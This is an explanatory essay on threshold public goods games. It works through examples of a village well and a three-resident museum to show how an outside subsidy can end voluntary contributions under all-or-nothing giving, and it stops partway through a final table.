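# When an external subsidy to a public project can reduce voluntary contributions

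## What makes people give to a project that needs a minimum sum?

Many shared projects, such as a village well or a town museum's collection, depend on voluntary gifts. The simplest way for outsiders to help is an external subsidy, a fixed sum that a charity or government pays into the project regardless of how much the group's members give. The members may respond by giving less, which economists call crowding out. The usual concern is how much of the subsidy merely replaces voluntary gifts. But some projects yield nothing until their funding reaches a minimum, and in theory a subsidy can make such a project fail when it would have gone ahead without help. This happens if the members stop giving and the subsidy is too small to cover the full cost. Explaining how this can happen requires knowing why people give to such projects in the first place.

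Suppose a village of ten households wants a well that costs 600 coins. The well is worth 250 coins to each household, or 2,500 in total, so it is worth digging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. The well is a public good as long as it does not run dry and nobody puts a lock on it. Because a household that paid nothing draws the same water as its neighbours, each is tempted to free ride, which means to enjoy the good and leave the cost to others. The encyclopedia's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why. If the others produce the good, I get it without paying, and if they do not, my gift will not bring it about, so in either case I do better to keep my money.

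That reasoning does not always hold for a well with a fixed price. My gift will get the well built if the others are one gift short, though not if they have given far too little. David Hume described such a case in 1739–40. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning the whole project". A thousand people cannot, he argued, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

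### One fixed gift or none

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) modeled this as a game in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. Each person makes a fixed contribution or none, and the group gets the good if enough people contribute. Suppose each household in the village can give 100 coins or nothing. The well's threshold, the minimum total funding a project needs before it yields any benefit (usually written τ), is 600 coins. The well therefore needs six gifts, and any more add no benefit. In the basic version of the game, givers lose their money if the total falls short.

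What a household gains or loses depends on how many of the other nine give:

| Other households that give | Keep the 100 coins | Give, no refund | Give, with a refund if the total falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| exactly 5 | 0 | +150 | +150 |
| 6 to 9 | +250 | +150 | +150 |

If we ignore the refund column for now, giving is better than keeping the money in the middle row, and worse in the top and bottom rows.

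The standard way to predict the outcome of such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The village has two kinds. Nobody giving is an equilibrium, because a household that gave alone would lose 100 coins and get no well. Exactly six households giving is also an equilibrium, because each giver gains 150 coins but would gain nothing by withdrawing, while each of the other four gains 250 and would gain only 150 by giving. No other number is stable. With one to five givers, there is no well and any giver could save 100 coins by withdrawing. With seven or more, any giver could withdraw and still have the well. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) restates the game for any gift that costs less than the benefit, and the same two kinds of equilibrium appear whenever the project needs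 more than one gift but not everyone's.

When exactly six people give, each giver is pivotal, meaning that the project would fail if that giver withdrew. This is the only self-interested reason to give. If a seventh person also gives, none of the seven is pivotal, so each would rather have their 100 coins back.

The equilibria change a little when the project needs only one gift or a gift from every member, as Nöldeke and Peña (2020) note in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. If one gift is enough, the game is the volunteer's dilemma. Nobody giving is then no longer an equilibrium, because any household that saw the others hold back would gain by paying alone. If every member must give, economists call the game an assurance problem. Everyone giving is an equilibrium because each gift is pivotal, so nobody can free ride. But nobody giving remains an equilibrium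 too, because a household that expects the others not to give has no reason to give.

Between these extremes, the village also has to settle who gives. Each of the 210 ways to pick six households out of ten is an equilibrium, and each household prefers the equilibria that leave it out. Dufwenberg and Patel give an office example in which the boss emails the staff that he must nominate exactly two union representatives. Everyone wants to have representatives, but everyone hesitates to volunteer.

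How much this hurts becomes clear if the households cannot settle the matter and each simply gives with the same probability *p*. A household's chance of being pivotal is then the chance that exactly five of the other nine give. By the formula that Nöldeke and Peña use, this is

$$\binom{9}{5}p^5(1-p)^4,$$

which peaks at about 0.26, when *p* is 5/9. A 26 percent chance of securing a benefit of 250 coins is worth 65 coins, and the gift costs 100. So no common probability of giving can hold up, and the only equilibrium in which all ten households behave alike is the one in which nobody gives. If the well were worth 500 coins to each household, a 20 percent chance of being pivotal would justify the gift, and the village could have some chance of success even without agreeing on names.

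Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, tested small groups, using real money, on a good that required a minimum number of givers. Groups that could communicate worked out how many givers were needed and then specified who they would be, which the researchers called designating a minimal contributing set. Those groups always got the good. Groups that could not communicate fell short 35 percent of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones gave more than the good required. The researchers attributed the success of designated sets to criticalness, meaning that each member knows the good depends on her gift and knows that the others in the set are in the same position. This hypothesis about motives fits the game closely, though talking may have helped in other ways too.

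### Refunds and gifts of any size

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a dike to separate two reasons a household may hold back. A plain is flooding, and the dike is useless unless it reaches six feet. A man who turns out to work wastes his effort if the others stay at home, but if they turn out, he would rather let them do it. The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will begin only if enough people gather to finish the dike, but the temptation to free ride remains. If the mayor insists that everyone must join, that temptation disappears too, because each person's refusal would stop the work.

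A refund rule, which returns givers' money if the total falls short, has the same effect as the mayor's first announcement. In the village it changes one cell of the table from −100 to 0. Nobody giving is still an equilibrium, but a household that offers 100 coins while the others hold back no longer loses anything. Dufwenberg and Patel describe the change using the idea of a *strict* equilibrium, in which anybody who changed their choice would be worse off, not merely no better off. With refunds, the strict equilibria are exactly those in which the necessary number gives. Outcomes with one to four givers also become equilibria, since the givers get their coins back and no single household can bring the total up to the minimum. Five givers is not an equilibrium, because a sixth household would gain by joining. This is why Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, leaving aside choices made at random,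 a refund preserves every existing equilibrium and adds others.

Most appeals for money let people choose how much to give. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied such an appeal for a streetlight, with gifts refunded if they fall short of the cost. Any set of gifts that adds up exactly to the cost is an equilibrium, provided nobody gives more than the light is worth to them. Giving less would lose them the light, and they would gain nothing by giving more. In the village, ten gifts of 60 coins would do, and so would two of 250 and one of 100. The project can also fail in equilibrium, but Bagnoli and Lipman argued that such equilibria rest on implausible expectations. Suppose a light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Neither would sensibly give more than 0.6, so a gift of less than 0.4 could never complete the sum. A person who sees this has nothing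 to lose by offering more. Once both rule out the pointless choices, only successful outcomes are left. The argument requires everyone to know what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption.

When people can choose how much to give, they can also split the total equally, and an equal split is easy to find without talking. In the threshold game in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), two players must together recycle 84 items. Many divisions of the work are equilibria, but only one is equal, with each player recycling 42 items.

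Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, tested the effects of partial contributions and refunds on groups of ten students, who played the same game for up to 25 rounds with 10 tokens each per round. Letting students give any part of their tokens, instead of all or none, raised contributions significantly. A refund helped most when the threshold was high. At a threshold of 75 tokens, the three groups without a refund gave on average 2, 31 and 4 tokens in the last five rounds, while the four groups with a refund averaged between 66 and 76. One of the groups with a refund averaged almost 74 tokens over its last five rounds but missed the threshold in every one of them. Each average comes from a single group, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference between the two rules is large.

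### Why the threshold matters

A threshold can give self-interested people a reason to contribute to a project. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) reports an experiment in which three people have 20 points each, and every point given to a common project returns half a point to each of them. Without a threshold, this is a linear public good, meaning that benefits rise in proportion to contributions from the first point on. If all three give everything, each ends with 30 points instead of 20. But whatever the others do, a person gets back only half of each point they give, so each earns the most by keeping everything, and the only equilibrium is that nobody gives.

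With a minimum sum added, the project pays out only if contributions total at least 39 points. If the other two give 13 each, I end with 26.5 points if I also give 13, or 20 if I give nothing. Giving leaves me better off because my 13 points also secure the return on everyone else's. But making up the shortfall is not always worthwhile. If the others gave only 19 between them, I could reach the minimum by giving all 20 of my points, but I would end with 19.5, less than the 20 I could have kept. If they had already given 39 without me, each point I added would lose me half a point, as in the linear case.

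A threshold creates outcomes in which self-interested people give, but it does not guarantee that a group will reach one of them. In an experiment by Rauchdobler and colleagues, people decided once for each threshold, without discussion or feedback. The imposed thresholds did harm unless contributors got a full refund, in which case the thresholds made no difference.

Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, combine this kind of return with the all-or-nothing gifts of Palfrey and Rosenthal. In one of their examples, a town will open a museum if its residents donate enough collectibles, which are hard to divide. Each member owns an endowment *e* and gives all of it or none. Once total funding reaches τ, each member receives a benefit of *m* per unit of that total. The reward level *m* lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person.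 Total funding therefore determines both whether the project succeeds and how much it is then worth. A member who is not pivotal would give up *e* and get back at most *m* times *e*, which is less than *e*, so she keeps her endowment. Chen and colleagues call an outcome a cooperative equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium and the project succeeds; here the term also requires that some members give.

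They also consider an external subsidy, a fixed amount δ that an outsider adds to the project. Suppose a charity puts 200 coins towards the village well. The households now have to raise 400 coins instead of 600, so any four of them can do it, and each of the four is pivotal. Gifts have fallen by 200, so there is crowding out, but the village still gets its well. Fundraisers often hope that announcing an early outside sum, which they call seed money, will also start people giving. But a subsidy can also make a project fail, and an example with three contributors is enough to show this.

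## How can extra money remove an outcome in which everyone gives?

The example comes from Chen and colleagues, who call their model of all-or-nothing gifts the pivotal participation game. Everything in it follows from one formula. If an outsider adds a subsidy of δ, member *i* ends up with

$$U_i(S)=e_i\,\mathbf{1}[i\notin S]+m_i\,\bigl(e(S)+\delta\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[e(S)+\delta\ge\tau].$$

*S* is the set of members who give, and *e*(*S*) is the sum of their gifts. The bold **1** equals 1 if the statement in the brackets after it is true and 0 if it is false. The first term is therefore the member's endowment $e_i$ if she kept it and 0 if she gave it. The second term is her benefit from the project, which is still her reward level $m_i$ times total funding once the threshold τ is met, but the total now includes the subsidy.

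The subsidy appears twice in the second term, with opposite effects on the incentive to give. It adds to total funding, so a successful project is worth more. It also counts towards the threshold, so the project may now succeed without a gift it needed before.

### Three collections and a museum

Chen and colleagues' example is purely numerical, but it can be applied to their museum. Three residents each own a collection worth 4 units (the endowment). The museum can open once it holds items worth 9 (the threshold), and each resident's benefit from an open museum is 4/11 of the value of what it holds (the reward level).

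The museum needs all three collections to open, because two come to only 8 units. If all three residents give, it holds 12 units, and each resident gets 4/11 of 12, or about 4.36. If one resident backs out, the museum stays shut and she has only her own collection, worth 4. Each resident does better by giving, though only by about 0.36, so everyone giving is an equilibrium.

Now a foundation donates items worth 2, whatever the residents do. If all three residents still give, the museum holds 14 units and each resident gets 5.09, which is more than before. But a resident who backs out leaves the museum with 10 units, which is enough for it to open. She keeps her collection, gets 4/11 of the 10 units, and ends up with 7.64, so everyone giving is no longer an equilibrium.

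In the village, a subsidy of 200 coins replaced two gifts and the well still got built. Here, it is not an equilibrium for two residents to give while the third free rides. The two givers would each get 4/11 of 10, or 3.64, and either of them could have 4 by keeping her collection. A single giver would do even worse, because the museum would hold 6 units and stay shut, and she would have given up her collection for nothing. The only equilibrium left is for nobody to give, which leaves the museum with the foundation's 2 units and unable to open.

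The formula gives these payoffs to one resident in every case:

| Other residents who give | No subsidy: keep | No subsidy: give | Subsidy of 2: keep | Subsidy of 2: give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.36 | 7.64 | 5.09 |

Without the subsidy, keeping is better in the top two rows and giving is better in the bottom one. With it, keeping is better in all three, even though each resident would have 5.09 if everyone gave and only 4 if nobody did.

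Chen and colleagues state only the numbers and the result that all three giving is a cooperative equilibrium without the subsidy, while no cooperative equilibrium exists when δ is 2. They derive this from a general condition and do not calculate the payoffs, but the table leads to the same answer. The table also rules out equilibria in which residents give with some probability, which their definition of equilibrium does not cover. Since keeping is strictly better in every row, a resident who sometimes gave would always gain by giving less often.

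The three reward levels in the example add up to 12/11, so each unit in an open museum is worth only about 1.09 units to the residents combined. Chen and colleagues expect a similar sum, around 1, in real projects. They offer the example only as proof that a subsidy can sometimes do harm, and most of their analysis of subsidies is about finding one that makes cooperation possible. The example appears in the full version of their paper but not in the shorter conference version.

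### Why neither three gifts nor two will hold

With three givers, nobody is pivotal once the foundation steps in. Before that, a resident who backed out lost the entire benefit of the museum, worth 4.36 to her. Now the museum opens anyway, and she loses only her share of what her own collection would have added, which is 4/11 of 4, or 1.45. In exchange, she keeps a collection worth 4.

Such a small donation can do this because the collections are indivisible. Two collections fall 1 unit short of the threshold, so without a subsidy the residents have to contribute a third, worth 4 units, to reach it. The foundation's 2 units also close the gap, which makes the third collection unnecessary even though the donation is worth only half as much.

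That missing value is why an outcome with two givers is not stable. Both givers would be pivotal, which was enough reason to give in the village because the well was worth 250 coins to each household however many of them paid for it. The museum's value to each giver depends on how much it holds. Each unit is worth 4/11, so giving up a collection worth 4 is worthwhile only if the museum ends up with at least 11 units. Three collections make 12 units, but two collections and the foundation's items make only 10.

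If two givers did get their money's worth, the subsidy would do much less damage. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) discusses such a case, "three in a boat, two must row". If two others are already rowing, the third person would rather rest, but if only one other is rowing, the third does better by rowing too, so two people row and the boat gets there. The foundation's gift also leaves a project that needs two people out of three, but those two would each spend more than the project is worth to them.

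### From a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the stag hunt as a game between two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can hunt hare alone. In its example, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, while a hunter gets 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Each does best to do whatever the other does, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first.

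Without a subsidy, funding the museum is a three-player stag hunt, also called an assurance problem. The encyclopedia suggests that this version of the game suits joint efforts that one person can ruin, such as keeping a lake clean.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. With the foundation's gift, the museum's collectors are in the same position. Each does better by keeping their collection, whatever anyone else does, but all are worse off if everyone keeps their collection than if everyone gives.

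To classify games with more than two players, Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, look at what a player gains by cooperating for each possible number of others who cooperate. For the museum, this is the payoff from giving minus the payoff from keeping:

| Other residents who give | Gain from giving, no subsidy | Gain from giving, subsidy of 2 |
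|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −4 | −0.36 |
| 2 | +0.36 | −2.55 |

By their definitions, the game is a stag hunt if the gains change sign once, from negative to positive, and a prisoner's dilemma if they are never positive and at least one is negative. Both definitions also require that everyone cooperating is better for each player than nobody cooperating, and that one player's cooperation never hurts the others and sometimes helps them. The museum example meets these requirements with and without the subsidy. The subsidy therefore turns Chen and colleagues' example from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although they use neither name. In the middle row, the subsidy reduces the loss from giving, since a second giver can now get the museum open. But the gain there is still negative, and the subsidy removes the only positive gain in the table.

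Some writers would call this a mild prisoner's dilemma. One of the stricter conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that each additional cooperator must raise the group's total payoff. A first gift to the museum does not meet this condition, because it leaves the museum shut and cuts the residents' combined payoff from 12 to 8. A second gift raises that payoff to 14.91, and a third to 15.27.

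These totals also show that the result depends on self-interest. If each resident cared only about the combined payoff of all three, she would not give alone but would give if at least one other person did. By Peña and Nöldeke's sign test, such residents would still be in a stag hunt after the foundation's gift, and everyone giving would still be an equilibrium.

### What agreement can and cannot do

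In the stag hunt, a resident's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. She could gain only 0.36 by giving and could lose 4, so she would need to be very confident that the others would give too. But if the three meet and agree to give, nobody who trusts the other two has a reason to break the agreement. After the foundation's gift, each would gain by breaking it, even if she were certain that the others would keep their word. She could work this out from her own payoffs, without knowing the others' plans or how they value the museum.

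Naming the givers in advance, which worked well in the experiment by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, would not help either. If the residents chose two people among themselves to give, both would know that the museum depended on them, but each would still prefer keeping her own collection to sharing a museum with 10 units in it.

Having residents give in public, one after another, solves the problem only if there is no subsidy. Without it, the last resident gives if she has seen two gifts, because 4.36 is more than 4. The second resident foresees this and gives if the first has given, and the first foresees both responses and gives too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about two hunters who act in turn. With the subsidy, the last resident keeps her collection whatever she sees, so neither of the others gains by giving.

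Hume's two neighbours could rely on each other to drain their meadow, but he also described a case more like the subsidized museum. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, one farmer's corn is ripe today and another's will be ripe tomorrow, and they could help each other with the harvest. The second farmer expects no help in return once the first harvest is in, so he does not help, and both lose their crops.

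A refund rule would not save the museum either. If the museum returned residents' gifts whenever it failed to open, each 0 in the payoff table would become a 4. Without the subsidy, giving would then never be worse than keeping, and it would be better when both of the others gave. With the subsidy, keeping would never be worse than giving, and it would be better whenever at least one other resident gave. A refund only protects residents from wasting a gift, but after the foundation's donation they have reason to keep their money even when the project would succeed.

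### What the subsidy costs

If all three residents would have given without the subsidy, total funding falls from 12 units to 2. The foundation puts in 2 units and the residents withdraw 12, so gifts fall by six units for each unit of subsidy. In the village, where the well still got built, gifts fell by one coin for each coin of subsidy.

The residents lose much less than the museum does because they keep their collections. Each ends up with 4 units instead of 4.36, so together they are about 1.09 units worse off. The foundation has also spent 2 units on a museum that does not open. The total loss is therefore about 3.09 units, unless the foundation can take its items back or use them for something else.

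All this assumes that the residents would have given without the subsidy. Nobody giving was also an equilibrium before the foundation arrived, and if the residents were already in it, the subsidy could not reduce their gifts. It would raise the museum's funds from 0 to 2, and the museum would stay closed.

Chen and colleagues show that matching funds, which add outside money in proportion to gifts, can remove the cooperative equilibrium from this same three-person game, just as a fixed sum can. In *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021) study a different model, where the cost of contributing varies from person to person. They find that valuable projects are usually more likely to succeed when they need more contributors, which suggests that a government grant can make success less likely.

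## For which projects and which amounts does this happen?

The foundation's subsidy of 2 units ended all voluntary giving to the museum, but a subsidy of half a unit or of 4 units would have done no harm. Whether a subsidy does harm depends on the level of total funding that results, and Chen and colleagues give an exact test.

### A floor and a ceiling for total funding

Write *F* for total funding, meaning the gifts of a group *S* plus the subsidy. The group is a cooperative equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold for every member *i*:

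$$F\ge\tau,\qquad F\ge\frac{e_i}{m_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F<\tau+e_i.$$

Chen and colleagues leave the proof to their readers, but it takes only a few steps.

Suppose the project succeeds, so total funding is at least τ. If the total would still reach τ without member *i*'s gift $e_i$, she is not pivotal and does better to withdraw it. She stays only if the total without her gift is below τ, so the total with her gift must be below a ceiling of τ + $e_i$.

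Below the ceiling, she is pivotal. She can either keep her endowment or give it and receive $m_i$ times total funding. Giving is at least as good for her if total funding is at least $e_i/m_i$. The project also needs τ to succeed, so the floor is the larger of $e_i/m_i$ and τ. People outside the group have no reason to join it, since the project already succeeds and another gift would cost them more than it returned.

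The ceiling rules out gifts the project could succeed without, and the floor ensures that the project succeeds and is large enough to repay each giver. For the museum, the floor is 11 units (4 divided by 4/11) and the ceiling is 13 (9 plus 4). Three collections total 12 units, which is within this range. With the foundation's 2 units added, three collections bring the total to 14, above the ceiling, and two bring it to 10, below the floor.

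### When giving survives every subsidy

If all members have the same endowment *e* and reward level *m*, then *k* givers bring total funding to *ke* + δ, so the total changes in steps of *e*. A cooperative equilibrium exists if some number of givers puts the total between the floor and the ceiling. Whether any number does depends mainly on *e*/*m*, the size at which the project repays a gift.

If *e*/*m* is at most τ, or equivalently *m*τ ≥ *e*, even the smallest version of the project is worth a gift to each member. The floor is then τ, and the ceiling is one gift higher. For any subsidy below τ, exactly one number of givers fits, provided the group has that many members. A larger subsidy means fewer givers, but the project still goes ahead. The museum would meet the condition if the reward level were 4/9 instead of 4/11.

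This does not require identical members. Chen and colleagues prove that without a subsidy, if $e_i/m_i$ is at most τ for everyone, any successful group with no spare giver is an equilibrium. The same argument holds with a subsidy, because the group then has to raise only the remainder.

If *e*/*m* lies between τ and τ + *e*, the floor rises to *e*/*m* while the ceiling stays put. The space between them is now smaller than one gift, so some subsidies leave no number of givers that fits. As the subsidy grows, the pattern repeats every *e* units, and the share of each cycle in which nobody gives is

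$$\frac{e/m-\tau}{e}.$$

For the museum, this is (11 − 9)/4, or one half.

If *e*/*m* is τ + *e* or more, the floor is at or above the ceiling and nobody gives. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three members each own 3 units, the reward level is 0.2 and the threshold is 11 units. The project would have to reach 15 units for members to get back what they gave, but at 14 units or more it would meet the threshold without any one member's gift. An outsider who wants this project built with a fixed sum has to pay all 11 units, and this subsidy cannot reduce giving because there was none.

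A subsidy that covers only part of the cost can end giving only in the middle case. At higher thresholds giving survives any such subsidy, and at lower ones nobody gives even without a subsidy. In a large group, the middle case is narrow. Suppose the reward levels of *n* identical members add up to *R*, so each has a reward level of *R*/*n*. Then *e*/*m* equals *ne*/*R*, and the middle case covers only thresholds less than one gift below that number. With three residents and *R* = 12/11, it covers thresholds between 7 and 11, a range equal to a third of the 12 units the residents own. With 100 such residents and the same *R*, it covers thresholds between about 363 and 367, a range equal to 1 percent of the 400 units they own.

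Differences between members can also protect a project. Chen and colleagues describe 15 people with a reward level of 0.35 and a threshold of 12. Ten of them own 2 units each and five own 5 each. Without a subsidy, six small givers form an equilibrium, and so do three large ones. If an outsider adds 3 units, large givers alone can no longer form one. Three would bring the total to 18 units, above their ceiling of 17, and two would bring it to 13, below their floor of about 14.3. But five small givers and the subsidy make 13 units, between the small givers' floor of 12 and ceiling of 14, so a cooperative equilibrium remains.

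### The harmful amounts for the museum

With a floor of 11 and a ceiling of 13, every possible donation to the museum falls into one of six ranges:

| Foundation's donation | Residents who give | Museum's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to under 1 | 3 | 12 to under 13, opens |
| 1 to under 3 | none | 1 to under 3, stays shut |
| 3 to under 5 | 2 | 11 to under 13, opens |
| 5 to under 7 | none | 5 to under 7, stays shut |
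| 7 to under 9 | 1 | 11 to under 13, opens |
| 9 or more | none | 9 or more, opens |

If a foundation raises its donation from half a unit to 2 units, the museum closes. The museum can open again if the donation rises to 4 units, but it closes once more at 6. A donation of 6.9 units leaves the museum 2.1 units short of its minimum. A resident who gave a collection worth 4 units would bring the total to 10.9, but would get a benefit of only 4/11 of that, or about 3.96 units, so no resident gives.

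A donation of exactly 4 replaces one resident's collection. Two residents give instead of three, the museum still holds 12 units, and each giver still gets 4.36. The harm comes from the part of a donation left over after it replaces as many whole collections as it can. A small leftover fits under the ceiling, and a large one makes up for most of a missing collection. A medium leftover does harm because it makes one collection unnecessary but is too small to replace that collection's value.

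Harmful donation sizes cover 4 of the 9 units below the threshold. This is slightly less than the half given by the formula, because 9 units is not a whole number of cycles. At exactly 3 or 7 units, the givers only break even.

The table lists the best outcome that self-interested residents can sustain, but they may not reach it. With a donation between 3 and 5 units, nobody giving is still an equilibrium, because a single collection would not be enough to open the museum. With a donation above 7 units, it is no longer an equilibrium, because if the other two residents gave nothing, the third would gain by completing the museum alone.

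### If residents could give part of a collection

The table has gaps because each resident must give everything or nothing. Suppose instead that residents can give any amount up to 4 units, with the same threshold and reward level. Then nobody wants the museum to exceed 9 units, because each extra unit costs its giver 1 and returns only 4/11. At 9 units, each resident's benefit is 36/11, or about 3.27. A successful outcome is therefore an equilibrium if the gifts and the subsidy total exactly 9 and nobody gives more than 36/11.

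Without a subsidy, the residents can give 3 units each. When the foundation adds 2, they can give 7/3 each, or about 2.33. Total gifts fall from 9 units to 7, the museum opens at the same size as before, and each resident ends up with 4.94 instead of 4.27. The same is possible for every subsidy below 9, because the residents have less left to fund while the benefit that makes a gift worthwhile stays at 3.27.

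This can happen even if gifts are not perfectly divisible. If each collection consisted of four items worth 1 unit each, and residents could give any number of them, three residents could still cover the shortfall without anyone giving more than three items. If the foundation contributed 2 units, for example, they could give three, two and two items.

Most fundraising resembles this version more than the original. In Cadsby and Maynes's experiments with a threshold of 50 tokens, groups that could split their tokens gave about 11 more tokens in the last five rounds than groups that could not, after allowing for differences in rewards and refunds. These experiments had no outside subsidy, so they do not test whether a subsidy is safer when gifts are divisible.

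Organisers can also make gifts of money indivisible. Bolle (2014) points out in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* that assurance contracts, which bind givers only if enough people sign up, often let people answer only yes or no. An appeal for a fixed membership fee would work the same way.

### If a larger museum were worth no more

The other condition is that the benefit grows with total funding. Suppose instead that each resident values an open museum at 4.36, whatever it holds. After the foundation gives 2 units, two collections are enough to open it. The museum would stay closed if either giver withheld her collection, and each prefers 4.36 to the 4 she could keep. The foundation's grant replaces one gift, and the museum still opens.

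This holds for any project with a fixed reward, as long as each member's reward exceeds the cost of her gift. Bolle shows that any group that needs every member's gift to reach the threshold is then an equilibrium, whatever the exact costs and benefits. A subsidy below the threshold makes some of these groups larger than necessary, but smaller groups are then just sufficient, so at least one cooperative equilibrium always remains.

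For a subsidy to do harm, a bare-minimum project must be worth less to each giver than her gift, and a somewhat larger one must be worth more. The benefit does not have to grow in strict proportion to funding. The museum's residents would respond to the foundation in the same way if 12 units were worth just over 4 to each of them and 10 units just under 4, with any reasonable curve between. Benefits that grow at a decreasing rate are common in these models. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* (1990), for example, analyses all-or-nothing participation in which each further participant adds less than the one before.

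A model from evolutionary theory can produce the same failure without any subsidy. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* includes a version of the stag hunt in which the prize grows with the number of cooperators. In one of its plots, at least five people must cooperate at a cost of 4/3 each, and the whole group shares a prize of 5/2 per cooperator. In a group of nine, five cooperators each get about 1.39, slightly more than their cost of 1.33. If an outsider lowered the minimum to four, the fifth cooperator would become unnecessary, and the other four would get only 1.11 each, less than their cost, so nobody would cooperate. Lowering the minimum can therefore be worse than paying into the project, because it makes a contribution unnecessary without adding to the project's size.

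A fixed reward protects a project only if members can settle who gives. Bolle works through a case with six people who each gain 2.8 from success and pay 1 to contribute. If all six must behave alike, the best equilibrium changes as follows:

| Contributions needed | Chance that each person contributes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
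| 2 | 30% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 71% |

Bolle is writing about voting here, but an outsider who supplied contributions one at a time would move the group down this table, making success less likely, then impossible, and then fairly likely again. The museum's pattern of harm and help therefore also appears with a fixed reward, but for a different reason. When three or four contributions are needed, a person who cannot predict what the others will do has too small a chance of being pivotal to justify contributing.

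De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, finds the same pattern in populations where groups form at random and more successful behaviour spreads. In groups of three, lowering the requirement from all three members to two ends stable cooperation if the cost of cooperating is more than half the benefit. In very large groups, lowering it from all members to all but one has the same effect if the cost is above about 37 percent of the benefit. A museum collection costs its owner 92 percent of the fixed benefit of 4.36, which is above both limits, so by this standard the residents would have to agree on who does not contribute. De Jaegher also notes that in simulations where individuals interact mainly with neighbours, cooperation has instead been highest at intermediate thresholds.

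*The Difficulty of Easy Projects* models a group whose members have different costs of contributing. By its reasoning, a grant that replaces some of the contributors a project needs can make a valuable project less likely to succeed, because it leaves the group with more members to spare. The same grant makes a project of very little value more likely to succeed, because fewer people have to contribute. The result for valuable projects reverses if very high costs are common enough in the population.

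### Projects that might fit

Chen and colleagues offer their museum as an illustration, and no actual museum is known to have lost its donors this way. A larger museum may well be worth more to its visitors. It is less clear that the gifts are indivisible, because a collector of stamps or paintings can usually give some and keep the rest. The model fits best if the museum accepts only complete collections or if owners refuse to split them.

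The same could happen when people contribute days of labour. A village might need a minimum number of workers to build an irrigation channel, and each further worker might extend it to more fields. Someone who has to travel to the site may reasonably offer a whole day or none. If a charity sent a few labourers, the villagers' turnout could collapse as the museum's donations did. But this is conjecture, and villagers who know each other can probably divide the work into half days or take turns.

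Treaties involve the clearest yes-or-no decisions, since a country either ratifies or does not. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, as Bolle recounts, needed ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It was easy to get enough parties, but the emissions requirement was hard to meet because the United States stayed out, and the treaty took effect only in 2005, after Russia had joined. The benefits also grow with participation, because more participation means larger cuts.

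However, an outside subsidy had no obvious way to count towards the treaty's 55 percent requirement. Money could persuade a country to ratify, but only ratifying countries' emissions counted. The nearest equivalent to a subsidy would be a large country that was certain to ratify whatever the others did, which might make smaller countries' participation unnecessary. Bolle argues that the 55 percent rule gave small countries little reason to think their decision mattered, and recommends a requirement close to 100 percent. But Bolle assumes fixed benefits and does not show that any country stayed out because another had joined.

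Real projects also seldom have a threshold that everyone knows exactly. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds that uncertainty about the cost often leaves a project underfunded in every equilibrium, in some cases even when the uncertainty is tiny. But uncertainty can also keep a subsidy from reducing contributions. Suppose the museum's residents think it probably needs 11 units to open, though 9 might be enough. With the foundation's 2 units, a resident who backs out leaves 10 units, which may be too few to open the museum. If she thinks there is at least a 70 percent chance that it needs 11, she does at least as well by giving when the other two give, so the subsidy no longer removes the equilibrium in which all three give.

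## Why can richer contributors be less able to cooperate?

If the residents' own collections are worth more, the museum needs fewer of them. This can make a gift unnecessary and end giving, just as outside money can.

Suppose the museum's threshold stays at 9 units and the reward level at 4/11, there is no foundation, and all three endowments rise together. If each collection is worth *e*, the three total 3*e*, which reaches 9 only when *e* is at least 3. If all three owners then give, each gets back 4/11 of 3*e*, or 12/11 of what they gave, a gain of about 9 percent. But all three giving is an equilibrium only if each gift is also pivotal, so the other two collections, worth 2*e*, must total less than 9. So *e* must be at least 3 and less than 4.5.

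When each collection is worth 4.5 units, two are enough to open the museum. If the other two residents give theirs, the third ends up with 7.77 units by keeping her collection (4.5 plus 4/11 of the 9 units given) and only 4.91 by giving it, so she keeps it. The museum then needs both of the remaining collections, but each of their owners would give up 4.5 units for a benefit of 3.27, so they keep theirs too.

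| Value of each collection | Fewest collections that open the museum | Benefit to each giver if just that many give | Best equilibrium | Each resident ends up with |
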